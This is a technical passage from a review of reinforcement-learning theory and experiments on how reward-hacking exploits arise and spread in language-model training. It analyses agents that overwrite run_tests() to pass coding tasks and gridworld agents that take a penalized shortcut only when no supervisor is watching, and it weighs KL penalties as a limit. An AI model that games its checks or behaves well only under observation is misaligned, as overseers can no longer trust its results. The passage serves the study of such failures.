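where $d^{\pi^*}(s)$ is the share of time that an optimal policy spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less, and $\mu(s)$ is the probability that a training rollout starts there. The coefficient is large if an optimal policy spends time in states where training rarely starts. If it is small, a small gradient does imply a nearly optimal policy, and the theory guarantees that a basic policy-gradient method gets close to the optimum in a number of updates that grows with the square of the coefficient. In the chain it is infinite, because every rollout starts in the same state. Starting rollouts evenly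 across the chain would bring it down to at most $H+2$.

For the coding agent, where rollouts start can therefore matter more than how many there are. Suppose 1% of its rollouts began with the first three steps of exploit C already done, perhaps because the environment kept files from an earlier attempt. The agent would then complete the exploit about 15 times in 76,800 rollouts, compared with 0.012 times before. As it became reliable at the last step, the third step would start to lead to reward as well, and the agent could learn the steps in reverse order. Earlier exploits can have a similar effect by making some of the steps familiar.

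### Slow learning from a good start

Spreading out the starting states does not always solve the problem. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that gradient ascent on softmax policies, which turn scores into probabilities as language models do, eventually reaches the optimum if the gradients are exact, the step size is small enough and every state has some chance of being the starting point. They did not say how long it takes. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed that it can take at least

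$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, where each single reward lies between −1 and 1. Here $\eta$ is the step size, $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The term $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. It appears in an exponent of an exponent, so the bound grows extraordinarily fast as tasks get longer.

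This obstacle is separate from the one in the chain. Li and colleagues gave the algorithm exact gradients, a starting policy that chose every action equally often, and rollouts that were equally likely to start in any state. The mismatch coefficient is then at most the number of states, and the learner isn't missing any information.

Exploits that take many steps can be slow to find because an early action that leads to a high reward can look bad until the policy has learned what to do next. In the meantime, training makes that action less likely. Softmax updates are proportional to an action's current probability, so the action recovers slowly even once it looks good. Li and colleagues built a problem in which these delays compound. Ignoring constants, the number of updates each main state takes is at least the number for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one state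 takes 1,000 updates, the state two places later takes more than 30,000, and continuing with every second state, the next takes 5.6 million and the one after that 13 billion.

Both theorems are worst-case results. They prove that policy gradients can be this slow on problems designed to be hard, not that they usually are. By contrast, methods that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its size. The natural policy gradient, which rescales each update so that rare actions are not held back, needs a number of updates that does not depend on the number of states, although this guarantee assumes exact knowledge of how good each action is. Language models differ from both examples because they share parameters across situations and start with a great deal of knowledge, so their probability of taking the right next step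 may be far above chance.

### Language models in gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four small puzzles that Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had designed for simpler agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent moves one cell at a time on a grid, which the model receives as text. It trains on an observed reward, which serves as the proxy reward, and the researchers also record a hidden reward that reflects the true objective. Çağatan and Zhao did not tell the models the goal. They used GRPO with groups of four attempts and up to 50 moves per attempt.

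Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models locked into exploits before discovering the safe behavior. Whether better exploration would have helped depends on which policy is optimal under each reward, which differs between the puzzles.

In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to sail clockwise around a ring of eight cells, four of which have arrows. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) gives the agent 3 points for entering an arrow cell in the right direction and −1 for every move. A lap earns 12 points and loses 8, while stepping on and off a single arrow cell earns 3 and loses 2, so both average half a point per move. Over 50 moves, each strategy earns about 25 points, which is optimal under the observed reward. The hidden reward is about 50 for laps and 0 for going back and forth.

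Trained models of every size found the back-and-forth exploit almost at once but, according to Çağatan and Zhao, never sampled the policy of completing laps. The exploit takes far fewer moves. An agent moving at random next to an arrow would step on and off it 1 time in 16, but would complete a lap in its next eight moves 1 time in 65,536. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models finished with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. They were already close to the maximum observed reward, so training would barely have favored laps even if the models had discovered them. The lap policy, which Çağatan and Zhao call globally optimal, is optimal only for the hidden reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, one of the larger models they tested without training, did complete laps, scoring 48 on the hidden reward and 24 on the observed one, about the same observed reward as the trained models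 got from the exploit.

In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut across a penalty tile or a longer detour around it. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see when it is. Crossing the tile deducts 30 points from the observed reward only when the supervisor is present, but always deducts 30 points from the hidden reward. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reports that the shortcut earns 47 observed and 17 hidden points without the supervisor, while the detour always earns 41 of both. The first three rows of the table average these values over episodes with and without the supervisor, and the last two show approximate results after training.

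| Policy | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| Take the shortcut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the detour | 41 | 41 |
| Trained model, 7 billion parameters (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Trained model, 14 billion parameters | 40 | 25 |

The optimal policy under the observed reward takes the shortcut only when nobody is watching, while the optimal policy under the hidden reward always takes the detour. The 7-billion-parameter model scored somewhat below a policy that always takes the shortcut, which fits the researchers' account that it never discovered the detour. That account does not fit the largest model. A policy that always takes the shortcut can get at most 17 points of hidden reward, so the largest model, which scored 25, must have taken the detour in at least a third of episodes. It was approaching the proxy-optimal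 policy, but its runs stopped before fully converging. With more training, it would probably have become better at behaving well only under supervision.

Çağatan and Zhao also tried prompts that encouraged exploration by telling the model that visiting unfamiliar areas could reveal important information, that a path which looked worse might pay off, and that it should question the obvious move. In Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first but then settled on the same shortcut. Showing it its last ten moves instead of two didn't help either. When the supervisor is away, even a model that explores perfectly should settle on the shortcut, because it earns 6 more points of observed reward than the detour. When the supervisor is present, the detour earns 24 points more than the shortcut, so a model that keeps taking the shortcut has failed to find a better policy under its own reward.

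The older, much simpler agents that Leike and colleagues trained did find the observed optimum in both puzzles, after starting from random moves and training for a million steps. In Absent Supervisor they took the shortcut when the supervisor was away, and in Boat Race they went back and forth. The researchers noted that getting the agents to maximize even the visible reward took considerable tuning, because random moves explore a grid inefficiently.

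In the other two puzzles, the rewards do not conflict, so the same policy is optimal under both. In Distributional Shift, the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava, and models of every size learned to do so. In Island Navigation, it must reach a goal without stepping into water, but the models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. This ends the episode, so it loses fewer points than wandering around for 50 moves, but reaching the goal would have earned about 45 points. Because of poor exploration, these models did not find the policy that is both safe and proxy-optimal. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but the others did not do so reliably, which is weak evidence that size helps.

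Two changes to the training algorithm did not fix these failures. The first gave credit to individual moves instead of whole attempts. This did not help in Absent Supervisor or Island Navigation because the models' samples contained no better moves to learn from. The second added a bonus for randomness in the model's choice of tokens. A small bonus changed nothing important, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that this kind of randomness varies single choices, but to find a different route, the model must stick with an unusual plan for many moves.

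## How fast a sampled exploit spreads within a finite run

An exploit that earns reward as soon as the policy samples it still has to become common before training ends. The time this takes depends heavily on how rare the exploit was at the start. A model small enough to solve by hand shows why.

### A policy with two behaviors

Suppose a policy either uses an exploit, with probability $p$, or does something else that earns $\Delta$ less reward on average. As before, each behavior's logit moves in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the policy's average. The exploit beats the average by $(1-p)\Delta$, so with learning rate $\eta$ its logit rises at the rate $\eta\,p(1-p)\Delta$, and the other logit falls equally fast. Converting logits to probabilities multiplies the change by a further $p(1-p)$, so

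$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2\eta\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

The probability $p$ of a rare exploit therefore grows at a rate proportional to $p^2$. One factor of $p$ comes from how rarely the policy samples the exploit. The other arises because a given rise in a logit increases a small probability in proportion to its current value. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) has the same squared factor in its equation for GRPO with one good and one bad class of answer.

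Starting from $p_0$, the exploit reaches one half of all rollouts after a time

$$T=\frac{1}{2\eta\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right],$$

which is close to $1/(2\eta\Delta p_0)$ when $p_0$ is small. The natural policy gradient removes one of the factors of $p$, which leaves

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\Delta\,p(1-p),\qquad T=\frac{1}{\eta\Delta}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

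This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) identified the extra factor of $p$ as the reason ordinary policy gradients are slow to revive a rare action.

The table gives the time exploits A and B take to reach one half. Each row uses its own unit of time, so times can be compared only within a row.

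| Training rule | Exploit A (1 in 1,000) | Exploit B (1 in 100,000) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 1,013 | 100,022 | 99 |
| GRPO with extremely large groups | 63 | 632 | 10 |
| Natural gradient | 6.9 | 11.5 | 1.7 |

Under the ordinary policy gradient, exploit A spends half of its growth time going from a frequency of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, and 89% of it below 1%. Someone watching the run would see almost no change and then a sudden takeover, although the same equation governs both stages.

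The middle row comes from GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick give the exact average update for a policy with a single logit. If only the exploit passes, and it is so rare that a group of $G$ attempts seldom contains more than one, the update is about $p\sqrt{G-1}$. This is still proportional to $p$, so the time the exploit takes to spread grows as $1/p_0$. In groups of eight, the division makes it spread about three times as fast at the same learning rate. The scaling changes to $1/\sqrt{p_0}$ only when each group contains many exploits, which for exploit A would require groups of several thousand attempts.

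The model also explains why the number of times an exploit is rewarded before takeoff varies so little. The expected number of rewards while an exploit grows from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is proportional to $\ln(p_1/p_0)$. To reach 5% of rollouts, exploit B must be rewarded only about twice as many times as exploit A, but those rewards come far more slowly. These figures are averages, and exploit B may never appear in a run as short as the coding agent's, so the outcome of any one run depends more on chance than on the equation.

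### Measured spreading times

In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the onset step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as the policy-gradient formula predicts. With $p_0$ set to exposure divided by the 256 rollouts per step, and the same definition of onset (a rise of 5 percentage points), doubling exposure from 2 to 4 should bring onset forward by 55% under the policy gradient and 28% under the replicator equation, compared with 51% on the fitted curve.

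The constant in that curve is less reliable than its slope. When only two patterns competed, exploits took off at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, because reinforcement had raised their reward rate by more than in the earlier runs. The slope may not hold everywhere either. In Prime Intellect's experiment with secret words, "midnight" started out about five times as common as "copper" but reached half the stories only two and a half times as fast. The updates there were very large, and many optimizers scale up small gradients, which would weaken the dependence on $p_0$.

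The exploit in *Steering RL Training* started almost exactly as rare as exploit A. A model with 4 billion parameters solved LeetCode programming problems. The model's prompt stated that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could define this function itself and so replace the real tests. Before training, the model exploited this loophole or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. In every run without countermeasures, the exploit became dominant after roughly 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. Afterwards, the model successfully used it in place of a correct solution on 79% of test problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem but still replaced the tests.

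With 256 rollouts per step, an initial rate of 0.09% gives an exposure of at most 0.23. The curve fitted by Lyu and colleagues would put onset after step 1,200. *Steering RL Training* used a learning rate 70 times higher, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the project trained only a small set of added weights, which usually requires a higher rate. Whatever the cause, an exploit that starts at 1 in 1,000 rollouts can be too rare to matter in one run and take over within 100 steps in another.

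Definitions of onset also differ. *Steering RL Training* counts a run as hacked once exploits outnumber correct solutions in a training step. Wang and colleagues require both a gap between the proxy reward and a clean reward and a high share of exploits among top-scoring outputs. They determine onset under 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common result. Because an exploit spreads quickly once it is no longer rare, changing the definition often moves onset less than changing the learning rate does.

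### Competition from honest solutions

So far, honest attempts have earned a fixed amount, $\Delta$, less than the exploit. If honest attempts fail, $\Delta$ is 1. If they earn 0.8 on average, $\Delta$ is 0.2 and the exploit takes five times as long to spread. In GRPO, this slowdown occurs because a model that reliably solves 80% of its tasks learns nothing from the groups sampled for those tasks, so only the remaining 20% of tasks favor the exploit.

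Honest work also improves during training, which can make the exploit rarer before it spreads. The research group Geodesic studied this with a toy policy that can fail for a reward of 0, attempt the task faithfully for an average of 0.8, or use an exploit that always earns 1. The policy learns the exploit when it starts out as likely as a faithful attempt. If the exploit starts out much rarer, the policy first learns to do the task faithfully and switches to the exploit only if training goes on long enough.

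A sampled exploit can take a very long time to overtake faithful behavior. Suppose the policy starts with 10% faithful attempts, 1% exploits and 89% failures. Under Geodesic's equations, with exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, faithful attempts reach 98% after about 60 units of time. By then exploits have fallen to about 0.55%, and they keep falling to a low of about 0.3%. They overtake faithful attempts only after about 2,000 units, more than 30 times as long as the policy took to learn the task. A developer who stopped training at 200 units would have a model that looks well trained but is not proxy-optimal.

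The exploit becomes rarer because the probabilities must sum to one. In this kind of model, if faithful attempts make up a share $f$ of rollouts and failures make up nearly all the rest, the probability of an exploit that the policy never samples changes in proportion to $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. When $f$ rises from 60% to 98%, an exploit's probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,500, and by the $1/p_0$ rule it takes about 3.5 times as long to spread. A loss of diversity can therefore protect against an exploit even when nothing penalizes it.

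With exact gradients, this protection is temporary. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that once the best action's logit rises faster than all the others, the action's probability never falls again. But with sampled rollouts, the exploit may become so rare that it does not appear again during the run.

### How an early lead grows

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved that when an exploit and an honest solution both earn full marks, training increases the ratio of the more common one to the less common one as long as some worse behavior remains. Both have the same advantage, but the policy samples the more common one more often, so its logit rises faster.

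Their proof replaces each logit $z_i$ by $v_i=e^{-z_i}$, which is small for common behaviors. For two equally rewarded behaviors, the difference $c=v_2-v_1$ stays constant throughout training. If behavior 1 is the more common one, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=\frac{v_2}{v_1}=1+\frac{c}{v_1},$$

and $v_1$ shrinks as training makes behavior 1 more likely, so the ratio rises. Under the natural gradient the ratio would not change.

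A small lead can grow into near-total dominance. Suppose 10% of attempts are honest solutions, 5% are exploits that earn the same reward, and 85% fail. By the time failures have fallen to 2%, honest solutions make up 92% and exploits 6%, so a ratio of 2 to 1 has become about 15 to 1. If the starting shares are reversed, the exploit ends up at 92% and crowds out the honest solutions that the developers wanted, even though those were available from the start and scored just as well.

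Chance can create the lead too. Geodesic simulated many runs that started with two equally rewarded actions at equal probability. The action a run happened to sample more often early on tended to become dominant, and results varied most among runs with small batches and large updates. Early sampling also affected which behavior a run learned when the exploit earned more than faithful work. From some starting points, training with exact gradients led to faithful behavior within the training budget, but some runs that relied on sampling drew the exploit early and learned it instead. A favorable starting policy therefore makes a takeover less likely but doesn't rule it out.

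All of these models assume that training only shifts probability between fixed behaviors. Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model for which this is nearly true. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to answer as one of two characters, with about equal probability. Each character answered multiple-choice questions with one label and refused the same questions with the other label. Reinforcement learning on one label made the model use the character that answered those questions almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on that label and fell from 40% to zero on the other. In a model designed for it, then, selection between existing behaviors can dominate training.

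In ordinary networks, learning one behavior also changes others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived when exploits gain on correct solutions if both pass the checker. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in parameter space that raise the log-probability of correct solutions, exploits and rejected answers, and let $q$ be the exploits' share of accepted answers. That share grows when

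$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2>0.$$

If each of the three groups is a single behavior with its own logit, the condition reduces to $q>1/2$, so the more common behavior wins, as Barzdukas and colleagues found. In a real network, the first term can be positive, meaning that changes that make correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones make exploits even more likely. Exploits can then gain share even when they are rare. The second term grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so the process can reinforce itself. If the second term is too small to outweigh a negative first term, honest solutions win.

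### Predicting onset for a whole training recipe

No one can determine $\Delta$ and these interactions for a real model in advance, but a simulator can learn them from completed runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 GRPO runs with 33 training recipes and more than 19.3 million rollouts. A recipe is a combination of starting policy, prompt order, learning rate and number of rollouts per prompt. The models had 0.6 or 4 billion parameters and worked on LeetCode problems with one of two loopholes. In 305 runs, the model could replace run_tests(), as in *Steering RL Training*. In the other 20, the model got full reward for passing the few examples shown in the prompt, so it could hardcode their answers. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are exploits.

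For every prompt, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, an exploit and anything else. It begins with logits estimated from the untrained policy and keeps a running offset $D_t$ that represents the effect of training. At each step it draws imaginary rollouts from the current probabilities, normalizes their rewards within each prompt as GRPO does, and updates the offsets by

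$$g_t=A_t\odot D_t+b_t,$$

$$M_{t+1}=\beta M_t+(1-\beta)g_t,\qquad D_{t+1}=D_t+\rho_t M_{t+1}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The term with $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made, while $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on the rollouts just drawn, including those for other prompts, so an exploit rewarded on one problem can become more likely on another. $M_t$ smooths the updates over time, and $\rho_t$ follows the learning rate. Deng and colleagues fitted these effects to recorded runs and then simulated new recipes many times, because runs with the same recipe can have quite different onsets.

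In the main test, the simulator was fitted to ten runs of the smaller model and then predicted the median onset for eight recipes on the larger one. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when five real runs of the target recipe were used to predict the median of five others. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. It had little advantage in predicting the early onset that 80% of runs would exceed, which matters most to a developer choosing a safe run length. Its loss on that prediction was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for the five real runs.

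The 11.3% slightly understates the simulator's error because the average includes the recipe with a lower learning rate, for which both methods had an error of exactly zero. Runs that never reached onset were counted as reaching it at the last step, so probably none of the runs with this recipe reached it. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the other method, so the simulator is still more accurate.

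Onset tended to come earlier with more rollouts per prompt, as the two-behavior model predicts. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt multiplies the average GRPO update for a rare exploit by $\sqrt{63/15}$, or about 2. The exploit should then take over in about half as many steps, but after about twice as many total rollouts.

The order of the prompts also affected when onset occurred. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier onset than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the hard problems are left for later, when few correct solutions compete with the exploit. They used the simulator to choose four hand-designed orderings and then trained real models on them. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings, and the share of correct solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

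### Why the initial rate is not enough

Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial rate of exploitation can take longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. This is compatible with the success of exposure, which is built on the initial rate, because Lyu and colleagues mainly used exposure to rank exploits within a single run. Exploits in the same run share a learning rate, prompts, group size and honest competition, so these training conditions largely cancel and the order depends on propensity and acceptance by the judge. The training conditions no longer cancel when comparing runs with different recipes. In the formula $1/(2\eta\Delta p_0)$, doubling $p_0$ does not bring onset forward if $\eta$ or $\Delta$ falls by more than half.

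In Lyu and colleagues' data, for example, even high exposures led to no takeoff on easy problems. Their timing curve worked across runs only because those runs used the same training settings and similarly hard problems. Another coding study, *CATCH* by Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026), deliberately built loopholes into its tasks. According to Lyu and colleagues' summary, it showed that initial propensity and the difficulty of earning reward both affect when exploitation emerges.

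An average rate also doesn't show which exploits lead to others. In the runs with visible examples, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first, and programs with hardcoded answers were much rarer, but the hardcoded ones eventually dominated. Deng and colleagues used the fitted simulator to rank prompts by how much an exploit on one increased exploitation on the others. The top-ranked prompt had produced a program that returned memorized answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else.

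### Stopping a run or closing the loophole

The simplest way to keep an exploit rare is to end training before it starts spreading quickly. That works only if the developer notices the exploit in time or can predict when it will spread, and its slow early growth gives little warning. Closing the loophole is more direct, but another exploit may soon replace the blocked one, as happened in the runs by Lyu and colleagues.

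*Steering RL Training* tested removing flagged exploits from the update and, separately, subtracting reward from them, without changing the environment. With a perfect detector, the penalty kept exploitation near zero, while under removal it rose gradually to 0.9%. Removal stopped direct reinforcement of the exploit, but correct solutions that also replaced the tests still earned reward and became more common.

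With imperfect detectors, most runs either stayed clean or reached exploitation rates of 40% to 60%, as expected if growth speeds up once an exploit is no longer rare. In one run the detector discarded more than half of the rollouts, so the exploits it missed made up most of what remained. Penalties failed when exploits, including undetected ones, still had a higher average reward than attempts overall. In the two-behavior model, this means the penalty reduced $\Delta$ without making it negative.

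Closing a loophole late can also slow recovery, because honest solutions may have become rare by then. In some runs of *Steering RL Training*, the model kept replacing the tests but gradually stopped giving correct solutions alongside them. If honest solutions have fallen to 1 in 1,000 when the loophole closes, they will spread as slowly at first as exploit A did. Hennes and colleagues showed this effect in a game where a player wins by matching an opponent's coin. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. A policy-gradient player adapted slowly to the switch because it had almost stopped choosing tails. When the researchers added a third option that always lost, the policy-gradient player's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of an algorithm based on the replicator equation stayed constant.

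## What a KL penalty changes

A developer can remove, penalize or block only the exploits that someone has identified. A KL penalty needs no such list, because it charges the policy for any move away from the reference policy. It also changes what training aims at. For a single task, the policy now maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Depending on $\beta$, the policy with the best trade-off may be far from any proxy-optimal policy or almost identical to one.

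### The best policy under the penalty

The best trade-off has an exact formula, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Write the objective as a sum over outputs, add a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities summing to one, and set the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$R(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

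Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*_\beta(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all outputs. In other words, take each output's reference probability, multiply it by $e^{R/\beta}$, and rescale. At $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier for an output worth 1 is about 22,000 times the multiplier for an output worth 0.

Suppose an exploit with reference probability $p$ earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Its share of the optimal policy is

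$$q=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

This exceeds one half when $\beta$ falls below $1/\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which for a rare exploit is about $1/\ln(1/p)$. The table applies the formula to the coding agent on a task it cannot solve honestly, with only one exploit available at a time.

| Exploit | Threshold $\beta$ | Share at $\beta=0.2$ | Share at $\beta=0.1$ | Share at $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
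| A (1 in 1,000) | 0.145 | 13% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| B (1 in 100,000) | 0.087 | 0.15% | 18% | 99.98% |
| C (1 in 6.25 million) | 0.064 | 0.002% | 0.35% | 98.7% |

Exploit A is 6,250 times as common as exploit C, but its threshold is only 2.3 times as high. Only a narrow range of penalties makes one exploit nearly universal and the other not worthwhile.

The formula doesn't change the ratio between outputs that earn the same reward. If all three exploits were available, A would account for 99% of the exploits and C for about 1 in 6,300. On a task that the agent solves honestly half the time, exploit A would make up only 1 in 500 passing attempts, however small $\beta$ is. A pass/fail exploit can dominate the penalized optimum only on tasks where honest success starts out rarer than the exploit.

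The KL penalty makes it harder for training to increase behaviors that are rare in the starting model, whether they are exploits or skills. Dymetman points out that the same $\beta$ therefore has very different effects on different starting models. To hold exploit A to 1% of rollouts, the coding agent's developers would need a $\beta$ of about 0.43. On tasks where no exploit works and the agent starts with a 10% honest pass rate, that penalty would also limit the honest pass rate to about 53%. A $\beta$ of about 0.145 is enough to hold exploit B to 1%, and with that penalty the honest pass rate on the same tasks could still rise to 99%.

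### An optimum that training may never reach

At $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy would use exploit C in almost 99% of rollouts, but a run of 76,800 rollouts has only about a 1.2% chance of sampling C at all. If the run never samples C and nothing else on the task earns reward, the policy stays at the reference, where the penalty is zero. The optimal policy would score about 0.22 higher, even after the penalty is subtracted.

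For an exploit that the policy does sample, the two-behavior model shows what the penalty does to its growth. Adding the penalty to that model gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2\left[\Delta-\beta\ln\frac{p/(1-p)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}\right].$$

The second term in the brackets penalizes drift from the initial policy. It is zero at the start and grows only with the logarithm of how much more common the exploit has become. Since a rare exploit stays close to its initial frequency for most of its growth time, the penalty barely delays it. With $\Delta=1$, exploit A takes about 2% longer to reach half of all rollouts at $\beta=0.02$ and 14% longer at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.2$ it stops growing at 13% and never reaches half. So in this model the penalty mostly determines how far an exploit spreads, and has little effect on when it starts spreading quickly.

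These thresholds do not carry over exactly to GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group but does not rescale the penalty. For pass/fail rewards, this multiplies the reward for a success by roughly two or more, so the same $\beta$ restrains an exploit less than you would expect from the table. GRPO's usual penalty estimator also gives a biased gradient, so training does not optimize exactly the objective above.

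### How much KL an exploit needs

Dymetman's formulas also give the smallest KL divergence at which a policy can reach a given success rate. To raise an exploit from probability $p$ to probability $\mu$, any policy must pay at least

$$\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{p}+(1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-p}.$$

As $\mu$ approaches 1, this bound approaches $\ln(1/p)$. Making an exploit near certain therefore requires a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats for A, 11.5 for B and 15.6 for C. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.) The bound applies no matter how the policy carries out the exploit. If a developer measures a divergence of 5 nats on a task, none of the three exploits can be near certain on that task.

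The same formula shows that a modest divergence rules out little. Making exploit C 62,500 times as common, so that it appears in 1% of rollouts, requires a divergence of only 0.10 nats. A divergence of 1 nat allows C in up to 8% of rollouts and A in up to 22%. Averaging across tasks hides even more. If the policy used C almost every time on one task in a hundred and did not change on the others, the average divergence would be only 0.16 nats. For 1,000-token responses, that is less than 0.0002 nats per token.

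A large KL divergence does not prove exploitation, because a policy can change its wording or style in ways that greatly increase KL without affecting its reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made this point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and also warned that small, well-targeted changes could substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget.

Some training methods set an explicit budget for the divergence. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on training language models describes how the first work to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to these models adjusted $\beta$ automatically, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when the divergence was below. With a target of 1 nat, the 8% and 22% limits given above would apply on average, whatever value $\beta$ settled at.

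A KL budget also constrains the policy less if the reference is updated. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes periodically replacing the reference with the current policy, which lets training continue to improve. Suppose exploit C has reached 1% of rollouts when this happens. The KL divergence needed to make it near certain falls from 15.6 nats to 4.6, and the threshold $\beta$ rises from 0.064 to 0.22, so a penalty that would have kept the exploit rare may now let it dominate.

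### Reward models and the safe budget

Before the current wave of reasoning training, most of what researchers knew about KL and imperfect rewards came from studies of reward models, networks trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues studied reward models in an artificial setting where they could measure the true objective. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. They used its judgments to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained language models to score well on the proxies.

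The proxy score kept rising with the divergence from the initial policy, while the "gold" score from the large model rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R_{\mathrm{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This curve peaks and then returns to its starting level when the divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. The size of the trained policy mattered little, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

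At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score, so the gap between the two was wider. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run earlier would have done. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding might be sensitive to their training settings. Their experiments also concern errors that a policy can exploit gradually. A rare pass/fail exploit would not produce a smooth curve, because a run that never sampled it could move a long way without any loss from it.

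The peak depends on how well the proxy captures the true objective, and so on how much data went into it. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but could not fit a clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $r$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, the expected gain in gold reward is at most

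$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2rM)\}}.$$

The second term appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $n$ normal draws lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the average. A budget much larger than $\ln(rM)$ lets the policy exploit errors in the proxy but offers no further true gain. The safe budget therefore grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Doubling that number adds at most 0.7 nats, and multiplying it by 500 adds about 6, which is still less than it takes to make exploit A nearly certain.

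Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, and $\ln M$ itself explained 99.0%. The square root was clearly better for the larger proxies when the preference labels had no noise. These tests support the law for the peak reward, but the rule for choosing the budget comes from the theory.

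For each prompt, the researchers picked or reweighted responses from a fixed pool of 8,192, without any reinforcement learning. If exploit B worked on such a prompt, the pool would have only about an 8% chance of containing it. The law describes how well a proxy ranks responses that the reference policy produces fairly often, and gives little guidance about much rarer exploits.

### When a small divergence allows unlimited reward

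The rewards discussed so far either have a maximum or are roughly normal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely when the reward is neither. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper splits the proxy reward into true utility plus an error, and considers the case where the error makes the reward heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of a very large reward falls more slowly than any exponential.

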